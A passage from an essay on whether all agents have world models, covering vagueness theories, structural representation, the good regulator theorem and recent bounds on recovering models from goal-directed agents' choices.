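If we apply the second premise once, device 999 has a model. After 950 applications the thermostat has one, and after 1,000 the brick does too. A defender of the universal claim, that every agent has a model, will want to stop at the thermostat, because a brick isn't an agent. But the premise gives no reason to stop there, and a critic can also start from the bottom:

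- Device 0 has no world model.
- For every device from 1 to 1,000, if the device just below it has no world model, then neither does it.

Now the conclusion is that device 1,000 has no model, and since it runs a house as well as a person does, it's hard to see why a person would have one. The two step-by-step premises are logically equivalent, because "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", so neither is more plausible than the other. The premise implies that neighbouring devices never differ in whether they have a model, and therefore that the two ends of the series are alike, but it leaves open whether both have a model or both lack one. Anyone who thinks that people have world models and bricks don't has to reject the premise.

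Dennett doesn't need this premise to credit the thermostat with a representation. By his separate criterion, an internal state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that we can treat as rational. The plain thermostat already meets that criterion, so there is no magic moment later in the series. Someone with a stricter criterion can accept every detail of Dennett's story and still think that the first representation arrives with the eye, or with the geography, so the story doesn't settle which criterion to use.

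### Where the argument goes wrong

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the step-by-step premise. Epistemicists, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, think it is false at exactly one step. Perhaps device 412 has a world model and device 411 doesn't. They say we can't find this out, because the line depends on how people use the word "model", and tiny changes in usage would move it. Even a correct opinion about device 412 would be a lucky guess, because we would have held the same opinion if the line had fallen just above it.

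The view is consistent, though many people find it incredible that the way a community talks could pick out one part among a thousand. It also exposes a gap in the argument. Dennett's story makes it plausible that we could never find a magic moment, but that doesn't mean there isn't one.

Supervaluationists, following work by Kit Fine in the 1970s, think that nobody has decided exactly what the word means. There are many reasonable ways to make it precise. A statement is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Here are three ways of making "has a world model" precise, applied to Dennett's devices:

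| Device | Loose: a state tracks the room and guides action | Medium: several ways to find out the same fact | Strict: can draw conclusions about the room without sensing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| With eye and ear | Yes | Yes | No |
| With geography as well | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only the medium and strict definitions are reasonable, the plain thermostat definitely lacks a model, the device with geography definitely has one, and the device between them is a borderline case. If the loose definition is also reasonable, the plain thermostat becomes a borderline case too, because it meets that definition but fails the other two. It is then no longer true that the thermostat lacks a model, but it isn't true that it has one either. To establish the universal claim, its defender would have to show that the stricter definitions are unreasonable, not just that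 the loose one is reasonable.

McCarthy's definition of belief is similar. He expects that there may be several reasonably good ways to assign beliefs to a machine, and he counts the machine as believing something only if all of them include it. The supervaluationist approach has an awkward consequence. On every definition, some device is the first to have a model, so the statement "there is a first device with a model" is true, even though we cannot truly say of any particular device that it is the first.

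Degree theorists replace truth and falsity with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose that "device $k$ has a world model" is true to degree $k/1000$. On a common rule, a conditional loses as much truth as there is a drop between its first half and its second:

$$v(P \to Q) = \min\{1,\; 1 - v(P) + v(Q)\},$$

where $v$ is the degree of truth. Every step in the argument is then true to degree 0.999, which explains why each one seems so hard to deny. But the small losses accumulate. After 1,000 steps they add up to 1, and the conclusion that the brick has a model is completely false.

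This theory is the natural one for people who think that having a model is a matter of degree, but it doesn't establish the universal claim. In this example the thermostat has a model to degree 0.05, so it is nearly false that it has one and true to degree 0.95 that it lacks one. The theory also has the odd result that it is half true that device 500 both has a model and doesn't, since on the usual rule "P and Q" is as true as the less true of its halves. It's also hard to imagine what could make 0.05 the right figure for the thermostat rather than 0.06.

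### Graded and vague

A property is graded if things can have more or less of it. Words for graded properties are often vague, as "tall" is, but a property can be graded without being vague, or vague without being graded. The amount of money in a bank account is graded, yet there is a sharp difference between an empty account and one with a penny in it. "Sandwich" is vague, but few people would try to rank all food by how much it resembles a sandwich.

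The scale for models could resemble the bank account. Suppose that a room is too cold half the time, and that a thermostat registers whether it is too cold correctly with probability $q$, whichever is the case. The information that the thermostat's state carries about the room, in nats, is

$$I = \ln 2 + q \ln q + (1-q) \ln(1-q).$$

A thermostat that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.368 nats of information. At 60% it carries 0.020, and at 51% it carries 0.0002. The decline is smooth, but the information reaches zero only at exactly 50%, where the readings are no better than chance. Below 50% it rises again. A thermostat that is right only 10% of the time also carries 0.368 nats, because we can reverse its readings, as we could with the misprinted timetable.

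A smooth scale can have a sharp lower end, because an agent whose internal states are statistically independent of its surroundings isn't tracking them at all. But carrying some information isn't enough for a model. A brick warms and cools with the room, and its exact temperature may carry more information about the room than a thermostat's switch does, yet the brick doesn't use that information. Information and models probably begin at different points on the scale, and the point where a model begins could still be vague.

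A series without a sharp line can also have very different ends. Dennett himself thinks that thermostats and people differ in degree, but by so much that understanding how a thermostat works internally tells us very little about how a person does.

### A threshold that moves

Philosophers who study belief face a similar problem, because confidence comes in degrees but we say that people either believe something or don't. The Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke, holds that a person believes a claim if her confidence in it is above some threshold. On many versions, the threshold varies with the context. A passenger who is 80% confident that the bus will be on time might count as believing it if she is only going shopping, but not if it's the last bus to the airport.

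"Has a model" might work the same way. McCarthy is willing to say that a thermostat knows the room is too cold even after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so may help whoever has to repair it. Parents deciding whether to leave a machine in charge of a house with a baby in it would set the threshold much higher. The repairer and the parents could agree about everything the machine can do and still give different answers when asked whether it has a model of the house.

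This compromise is attractive because it allows for degrees while keeping a yes-or-no term. It also blocks the common inference that if everything has some of whatever the scale measures, everything has a model. A person who is 5% confident that it will snow doesn't believe, even a little, that it will snow. If having a model works like belief, an agent can have a small amount of what the scale measures and still have no model.

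But confidence already has a single scale, from 0 to 1, whereas the ranking of the two models of the bus depended on the measure and the passenger. Anyone who wants a threshold for models has to choose a scale as well as a point on it. The dispute between Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus may be partly about where to put the threshold, but not entirely. Marcus asks for a persistent record that the system can update, and a system could predict very well without keeping one.

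Thresholds also give odd results when we combine cases. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person can be 99.9% confident of each ticket that it will lose. If belief requires 99% confidence, she believes of every ticket that it will lose, although she is certain that one will win. A similar problem arises for models. Suppose that a device has a 0.95 probability of being right about whether a room is too cold, and that this is just enough to count as having a model of the room. In a house with 20 such rooms and independent errors, the probability that the device is right about all of them is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. By the same threshold, it has a model of each room but no model of the house. Showing that an agent has adequate models of many small matters therefore doesn't show that it has an adequate model of the world.

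### Agents without models

Some researchers go further and argue that plenty of capable agents have no world model. The best-known example comes from the roboticist Brooks, who called the world its own best model. A robot that needs to know where a chair is can sense the chair, and the reading won't be out of date. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. The robots had no central model. Each consisted of many parts running in parallel, and each part linked perception directly to action and interacted relatively little with the others.

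*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* recounts Brooks's later remark that people often criticised him for advocating "absolutely no representation". His design is less extreme. It removes the representations that parts of a system would use to communicate with each other, but leaves open whether a single part has an internal state that tracks something outside. If one part of the robot were a thermostat, McCarthy could still ascribe his three beliefs to it. The robots are good evidence that an agent can operate in an office without a central, explicit model, but they are a counterexample to the universal claim only for people who have already rejected the loose definition.

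It is also unclear how far the approach extends. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, grants that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning if a creature's senses respond to the properties that matter for its task. But he argues that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. A robot can avoid chairs by sensing them, but it can't use sensing alone to work out what would happen if somebody moved them tomorrow.

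The philosopher William Ramsey has a more general objection to attributing models to systems at the bottom of the scale. He argues that something should count as a representation only if treating it as one helps explain what the system does. A part of a mechanism doesn't qualify just because it responds reliably to one thing and causes another. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, the bend closes a circuit, and the circuit starts the furnace. That explains everything the device does, and adding that the strip represents the cold seems to explain nothing more.

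McCarthy answers that an explanation in terms of metal strips applies only to thermostats with metal strips, whereas "it registers that the room is too cold" applies to all thermostats. Dennett makes the same point about people by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. The Martians would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

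This is a strong answer for the stockbroker, because it's hard to see what else the different ways of ordering the shares have in common, if we can't mention what the broker wants and believes. It is much weaker for the thermostat. We can say that the heating comes on whenever the temperature falls below a set point, and this also covers thermostats of every kind without mentioning a representation. (The good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that a successful controller must contain a model, would help the thermostat's defenders if it proves that much.)

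### Springs, crickets and bees

Ramsey and others have tried to say what a representation needs beyond reliable response. Their favourite answer is structure, which is Craik's idea that a model shares the relations of the thing it imitates. On a map, the distances between dots correspond to the distances between cities. In general, there is a structural correspondence if we can match each internal state $v$ with an outside thing $f(v)$ so that

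$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

In a structural correspondence, two internal states stand in the relation $V$ exactly when the things they match stand in the relation $H$. A system that uses such a correspondence to accomplish a task has a structural representation. A detector only switches on in the presence of one sort of thing. In *Structural representations* (2017), Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that structural similarity helps to cause success and that representations which rely on it differ from detectors.

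The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that this is a difference of degree. They imagine a scale whose spring stretches a centimetre for every full gram of weight and doesn't move in between. It is less precise than an ordinary spring, but its length still corresponds to weight. The next spring stretches only at every second gram, the one after that at every fourth, and so on until the last stretches just once, at 100 kilograms, which makes it a switch that detects heavy objects. They conclude that a detector is a very coarse structural representation.

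This argument resembles a sorites argument but is better, because Nirshberg and Shapiro don't have to assume that a small change never matters. They can check that the last spring satisfies the definition by itself. Its longer state goes with heavier objects and its shorter state with lighter ones, so it can distinguish two situations. The series does have an end, though. If the spring moved only at ten tonnes and hung in a grocer's shop, it would always be in the same state and couldn't distinguish any situations.

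Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, accepts that detectors qualify on the loosest definition but argues that they fail stricter ones. His example is a cricket that listens for bats. Suppose a cell in its hearing organ fires 50 times faster when it picks up ultrasound than when it doesn't, and an injected substance changes that ratio to 100. If the two states still correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, the cricket will escape from bats as well as before, because it uses each state of the cell but not the relation between them. A traveller from Paris to Berlin, however, uses the relations between the dots on her map and would get lost if they were distorted.

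The same test excludes many detectors with more than two states. A light-sensitive cell may have a different firing rate for every brightness, but the animal would do just as well if we shuffled the rates, as long as each still had the right effect further on. In reply to a similar example, Nirshberg and Shapiro suggest that the structure is still there for anyone who knows how the system reads its own states. That may be true, but it makes structure too easy to find to serve the purpose Ramsey and others had for it. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are just analog representations, which typically include liquid thermometers and clocks with hands. That would also make structural representation a much less exclusive category than its defenders hoped.

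Artiga's stricter definition also admits some simple systems. Bees that learn to associate yellow with nectar meet it, because their success depends on the strength of the association. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, bees that learn to look for pink there will go hungry when the paint comes off, whereas bees near a field of sunflowers learn a connection that lasts. Yet such an association might consist of just two connected detectors.

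Artiga adds further requirements. One is that some component must respond to the relation between the internal states, as certain neurons may do when they detect that two others are firing together. Another is that the system must perform several kinds of mathematical operation on its states, as an insect seems to do when it compares a remembered view of a feeding place with what it sees now. The strictest definition also requires that the system be able to use its states outside the situation they represent. For example, before a rat runs along a path, cells in its hippocampus that stand for places on the path can fire in the order the rat will pass them, which suggests that it is planning the route.

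These requirements bring us closer to what most people mean by a model, but Artiga doubts that they mark the boundary of one natural kind. The extra features seem to account for most of what makes something a model, and they don't reliably occur together. For example, a body clock can keep time for days without outside light, so it meets the last requirement, although it may be only a detector of the time of day. Other proposed boundaries, such as the one between looking up an answer and simulating the process that produces it, could have the same problem. Each might be fairly sharp by itself, but an agent could cross one without crossing another.

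## What success at reaching goals proves about an agent's model

A good model should help an agent reach its goals. Several theorems are meant to show the converse, that an agent which reliably reaches its goals must have a model. They prove very little about an agent with one simple goal, such as the thermostat, even though it does keep the room warm. They prove a good deal about an agent that can pursue many different goals, each taking many steps.

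### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known attempt to prove that a brain which regulates well has to build a model of its surroundings. Until then, people had suggested this only as a possibility. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. In the paper's example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light. The system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is whatever happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is where the shot goes.

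They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log p(z_k),$$

where $p(z_k)$ is the probability of outcome $z_k$. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes spread out more evenly. The best regulators are the ones that make it as small as possible. (By this measure, a heating system that always keeps the house at 5°C is perfect.)

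The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators chooses its action as a function of the system's state. To see why, suppose that a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two different actions, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could shift some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread and reduce the entropy, so the regulator wasn't one of the best. In a best regulator, all the actions used in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one action for each state and discard the rest without loss.

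Conant and Ashby call the simplest best regulator of a system a model of it because the regulator's actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". If a heater has to run high on cold days and low on mild ones to keep a house at 20°C, its setting tracks the weather. But if the owner insulates the house so well that the low setting is enough in any weather, the simplest best regulator leaves the heater on low all the time. That constant setting is still a function of the weather, so the regulator still counts as a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*, and add that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

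The title also claims more than the paper proves. Conant and Ashby concede that some of the best regulators are not models even by their definition, and describe these as "unnecessarily complex". They start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and move by small changes through distorted maps to a plan of a subway system, without finding "any natural boundary dividing model from non-model". They also remark that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that after more than 1,700 citations, people still debate whether the paper shows what its title claims.

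### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the 1970 paper introducing the theorem might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a maths paper. People usually take "making a model" to mean working out the values of a system's variables, but a regulator can satisfy the theorem without doing that.

His repair relies on an information bottleneck, a point where the agent can carry forward only part of what it has observed. Suppose a passenger can study the bus records tonight but can take only a short note with her, and won't find out until tomorrow which trip she has to make. If she knew it would be on a Monday, she could just write "take the bus". Since any trip might come up, she has to write down whatever in the records bears on any of them. The shortest note that always lets her choose as well as possible amounts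 to a summary of how likely each bus is to be on time.

This gets much closer to what people mean by a model, but only for regulators that are both optimal and minimal, meaning that they carry forward nothing they don't need. Few real agents are either. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result in another direction, to outcomes that are partly random.)

### Doorstops and detectives

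Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, ask when an observer can consistently interpret a system as having beliefs. In their set-up, the agent has internal states and its surroundings have states too. In each internal state, the agent takes an action, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new state. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and surrounding state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it.

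For example, a simple thermostat might control a room that gains a degree each minute while the heater is on and loses a degree each minute while it is off. The thermostat senses only whether the room is "cold" (19°C or less) or "warm" (20°C or more), and turns the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm. The goal is to keep the room between 18 and 21°C. If the heater is on at 18 or 19 and off at 20 or 21, the room will stay in that range. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

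In general, if $R$ is the set that the pair never leaves, the belief that goes with internal state $x$ is

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\},$$

the list of outside states $y$ that can accompany $x$ within $R$. These beliefs also change as they should. Someone who believed that the room was at 18 or 19 with the heater on would expect 19 or 20 a minute later. A "warm" reading would leave only 20, and the thermostat's new state, "off", stands for 20 or 21. That is vaguer than it could be but not wrong, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The agent doesn't have to be simple or see everything around it, although the proof does assume that nothing happens at random and that time moves in steps.

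The same thermostat also fits other interpretations. Once the temperature settles, the room and thermostat alternate between 19 degrees with the heater on and 20 degrees with the heater off, and they never leave those two states either. An observer who starts from this smaller set can credit the thermostat with knowing the exact temperature. Nothing inside the thermostat determines which interpretation is right. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

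They also accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and they doubt that anyone should take that belief seriously. Most agents fall somewhere between the doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. An observer who counts every combination as good can even treat any object as a good regulator that "believes" its surroundings are in some state. So the theorem can make it true that every agent has a model, but the claim then loses most of its interest.

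### Fitting a model to behaviour

Decision theorists attribute beliefs in a similar way. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences among all her possible actions obey certain axioms of rationality, she behaves as if she were choosing the best action according to a particular set of beliefs and a particular set of values. An observer can then work out her model of the world from her choices.

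An agent can satisfy the axioms of rational choice even if its model of the world is completely wrong. A passenger who always takes a taxi could satisfy them by believing that the bus never comes on time, even if it always does. Richens and colleagues give a more extreme example, an agent that acts at random. An observer may be able to find beliefs and values that fit its behaviour, for instance by supposing that it values nothing, so any choice is as good as any other. But an agent can act at random without learning anything about the world.

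A theorem about what an agent has learned therefore needs to start from how well the agent does in the real environment, as the theorem by Richens and colleagues does.

### Goals with many steps

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of the transition probabilities with limited error.

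The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and picks an action. The simplest goals are to bring about one of a set of states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot either to repair a machine through a long series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

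No agent can be sure of success in an uncertain world, so Richens and colleagues compare it with the best possible agent. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1 - \delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible agent}).$$

If the best possible agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 60% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time. This requirement concerns only competence and doesn't assume that the robot has beliefs or that its choices obey Savage's axioms.

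### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose the weekday bus is on time with probability 0.8, and a passenger will wait for it on ten weekdays. She succeeds if she first steps to the left of the stop and at most $k$ of the ten buses are on time, or if she first steps to the right and more than $k$ are. She can't influence the buses, so her best choice is the likelier side, and her first step shows an observer which side she has chosen. Each bus takes two sub-goals (wait at the stop, then see the bus arrive on time or late), and the first step takes one more, so the goal has depth 21.

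When $k$ is 7, the left wins with probability 0.32 and the right with 0.68. When $k$ is 8, the left wins with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left when $k$ reaches 8. Dividing 8 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 0.8, which is exactly right here, although in general ten trials give only a rough estimate.

If the passenger uses model B, which puts the probability at 0.7, she switches at 7 and wins with probability 0.32 when she could have had 0.68, a failure rate of about 52%. In a similar bet over a hundred weekdays, with $k$ at 70, she would choose the left and win about 1% of the time. An error of 0.1 might never affect a single trip, but it can make her lose almost every time when the goal is long enough.

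A less than perfect agent can switch a little too early or too late, but only within limits. With ten trials and a failure rate of 0.6, the switch must still come at 7, 8 or 9. Richens and colleagues derive the general limit from Chebyshev's inequality, which restricts how often a random count can land far from its average. If there are $N$ trials and the true probability is $P$, the switching point $k^*$ satisfies

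$$|k^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $N$ turns this into a limit on the error of the estimate $\hat{P} = k^*/N$. Since $N$ trials make a goal of depth $n = 2N + 1$, the result is

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An observer can recover the whole model from the policy by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, regardless of how the agent was trained or how it works inside. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be general without a model, contrary to the hopes that Brooks's robots had inspired.

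For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. The guarantee builds up gradually from nothing. Even for a perfect agent, the bound is 0.71 at depth 2 and 0.5 at depth 3. Neither excludes anything, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. At depth 4 the bound drops to 0.41. (The goals in the proof all have odd depths, so strictly speaking the first real information comes at depth 5.)

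Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode transition probabilities fairly accurately if the goals it is tested on are deep enough. An agent that did only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth 1,001 would still have to encode a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so a fairly competent agent may have no information about unlikely accidents.

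### Looking only one step ahead

At depth 1 the formula gives no finite bound. Richens and colleagues show that this reflects a real limit, not a weakness of the proof, by considering an agent that is perfect at every goal it has to achieve at the very next step. This agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. If all its actions happen to have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities of those effects are, so its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1.

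A passenger who takes the bus instead of a taxi to make one appointment shows at most that the bus is no less likely to be on time. The probabilities could be 0.8 for the bus and 0.6 for the taxi, or 0.02 and 0.01. She may know both figures from years of studying the records, but her success can't prove that she does. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind don't need a world model. The theorem applies even less to a thermostat, which has a single goal and can't be offered bets.

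### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, retraining ten times for each amount of experience, and then gave them goals of various depths. At a maximum depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most.

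All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, because no real agent is likely to meet the theorem's requirement for every goal.

The experiment tests whether the procedure can recover an agent's model from its choices alone, and the procedure seems to do this well. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error for the least experienced agents only from 0.157 to 0.155, as we would expect if the procedure had already recovered most of each agent's model, including its mistakes. The experiment can't show that competent agents acquire models, however, because the researchers gave these agents explicit models to plan with.

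### Models in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that the theorem requires a competence that hardly any agent has. They prove that if an agent is less than perfect at some goal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 100% on some deep enough goal, because a deep goal can require the agent to repeat the one it is imperfect at. If it does 95% as well as possible on one attempt, it does less than 10% as well as possible when the goal is to succeed 45 times in a row.

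This applies to agents that choose actions from the present state and the goal, without using history. It doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the maximum depth in advance. But it suggests that a single failure rate for all goals will mostly reflect whatever the agent is worst at, even if it is excellent at everything else.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify a model one transition at a time. They use bets that depend on a single transition probability, and they ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$ successes in $N$ trials. The larger number is the better choice when the true probability is above $(r+1)/(N+1)$, so the agent's choices locate the probability between two marks on an evenly spaced scale. For a failure rate below 0.5, this gives

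$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

With $N = 10$, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the bound is about 0.088. Putting 10 into the formula of Richens and colleagues gives 0.25, which makes the improvement look bigger than it is, because their $n$ counts sub-goals and ten trials take 21 of them. At equal depths, the comparison is as follows:

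| Goal depth | Trials | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

The newer bound is tighter for short goals and looser for very long ones, because its second term depends on the failure rate and doesn't shrink as the number of trials grows.

Certifying transitions separately requires comparing the agent's choices with each transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it. Somebody who already knows an environment can therefore use the procedure to check which parts of it an agent knows, but the procedure can't certify an agent in an environment that nobody understands.

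Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on 4,000 steps each in a world of 20 states. With 100 trials, about 29% of the transitions they examined passed at a failure rate of 0.1, and 7% at 0.01. In a larger maze of 625 squares, they placed a key and a door where the agent's transitions had passed, and a pen and paper where they hadn't. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route, but often got stuck going in circles when it had to write on the paper. On this evidence, it is more useful to ask which parts of the maze the agent has a model of than whether it has a model of the maze.

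### New goals and new surroundings

All these agents face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Pursuing the same goals as the environment changes takes a different kind of knowledge. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published a proof that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what influences what. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

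To see the difference, suppose the bus stop has an electronic board that shows "delayed" whenever the bus is late and "on time" whenever it isn't. The bus is still on time with probability 0.8. A passenger who knows how often each combination occurs can plan any trip without knowing whether the board reports what the buses do or the drivers follow the board.

Then an engineer changes the board so that it always shows "on time". If the board only reports, the bus will still be on time with probability 0.8. If the drivers follow the board, the bus will always be on time. A passenger who could instead take a taxi that is on time with probability 0.9 should take the taxi in the first case and the bus in the second. But everything she observed before the change fits both explanations equally well.

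The transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they specify what follows from the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much. In their example, two features of the world change together, and which one causes the other usually can't be inferred from the probabilities alone. An agent could therefore have a perfect model by the standard of the 2025 theorem and still be unable to predict what its actions will do after a small repair to its environment.

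### What the theorems leave out

The theorem about deep goals assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. People and robots can't, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about the hidden part. Virgo and colleagues allow for a partial view, but they attribute a model to the agent without showing that it has worked out anything by itself.

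The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so nothing in its world is irreversible. Bets over a hundred buses make sense under this assumption because the passenger can wait for another bus tomorrow. But the theorem doesn't cover her knowledge that stepping in front of a train could kill her, which is the usual example of what a world model is for.

The theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how, or whether, the agent uses that model. Suppose an engineer calculated the best action for every goal and every history up to some limit, and stored the answers in a lookup table. The table would be a highly competent agent, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from it, although the table would never calculate anything. For most environments such a table would be impractically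 large, so a real agent that did equally well would probably use a more compact method, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Finally, the theorem implies nothing about agents that fail. An agent may know its environment well but plan badly, and then its choices won't reveal what it knows. Researchers may still find the model by examining the inside of the network. An illegal chess move by ChatGPT shows that its failure rate isn't zero, but doesn't prove that it lacks a model of the game. Failure is much weaker evidence against a model than the strong evidence for one that comes from success at deep and varied goals.

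### The three claims again

These results don't establish that every agent has a world model. Virgo and colleagues come closest to showing this, but they use "model" so broadly that even a doorstop has one. Richens and colleagues give a reason to doubt the claim, since an agent can achieve one-step goals perfectly without needing a model in their sense.

The smooth bounds are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that no sharp line separates a very bad model from none. They show that as an agent's goals get deeper, an observer can infer more about the model the agent must have. But evidence can build gradually even for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a suspect was in the house.

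The claim that people and machines belong on one scale has the strongest support. An error in a transition probability means the same thing whatever the agent is made of, and Richens and colleagues say their result covers both natural and artificial agents. If a person and a machine faced the same environment and the same goals, an observer could use the same bets to compare them. But the comparison would give a separate error for every transition, and combining these into a single ranking would again require weights.

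## Differences in kind that could mark a boundary

The bets that Richens and colleagues describe compare agents by the errors in their probabilities. But two agents can make the same predictions in very different ways, and researchers have proposed several of these differences as the boundary between having a world model and lacking one. If a system could become arbitrarily accurate without crossing such a boundary, models would differ in more than accuracy. The boundary might still be blurred, so intermediate cases matter too.

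### Looking up answers and computing them

A program could predict the board in tic-tac-toe without error by storing every possible sequence of moves with the board that results. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. They therefore define a world model by what happens inside a network, not by how well it performs.

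Their definition compares two routes from the world to a simplified picture of it. In their example, a neural network steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room. A camera turns the room into input, the first half of the network turns the input into internal activity, and the second half turns that activity into commands for the motors. The simplified picture is the robot's position on a floor plan. A person can get this position by looking at the room. A researcher can also try to get it from the network's activity, usually with a probe, which is a simple function trained to read a fact about the world from a network's internal activity. The network contains a world model if both routes give the same answer for every state $w$ of the room:

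$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))),$$

where $\varphi$ is the person's route, $\alpha$ is the camera, $f_1$ is the first half of the network and $g$ is the probe. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher has chosen beforehand. Otherwise every network would pass, because she could pick any $g$ and define $\varphi$ as whatever came out.

Even so, many trivial cases meet the definition, so Li and colleagues add some conditions:

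- A model is learned if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of which capital belongs to which country, so finding that picture inside a network may reveal more about the data than about the network.
- A model is emergent if no equally simple function can read it from the output. When the task is to sort reviews into happy and unhappy ones, it is no surprise to find a record of happiness inside.
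- A model is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked the writer's mood in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. When they fixed it at one, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at zero, unfavourable text.

A model can also be local, meaning it works only for some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more than local models in a general-purpose system.

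A plain thermostat is a poor candidate for having a world model. The bend of its metal strip tracks whether the room is too cold, but so do its input, the temperature, and its output, the position of the switch. Its model is also neither learned nor emergent, so anyone who claims that every agent has a world model, thermostats included, has to drop both conditions.

The lookup table for tic-tac-toe is hard to exclude because a linear probe may be able to read the board from its internal activity. If that activity is a long list of zeros with a single 1 at the row in use, the probe can read the board perfectly, since it can attach any board to any row. But the probe is then a second copy of the table. For cases like this, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first half of the network with a random function and training another probe on the result. If the new probe does just as well, as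 it would here, the first probe's success is not evidence that the original network represents the board.

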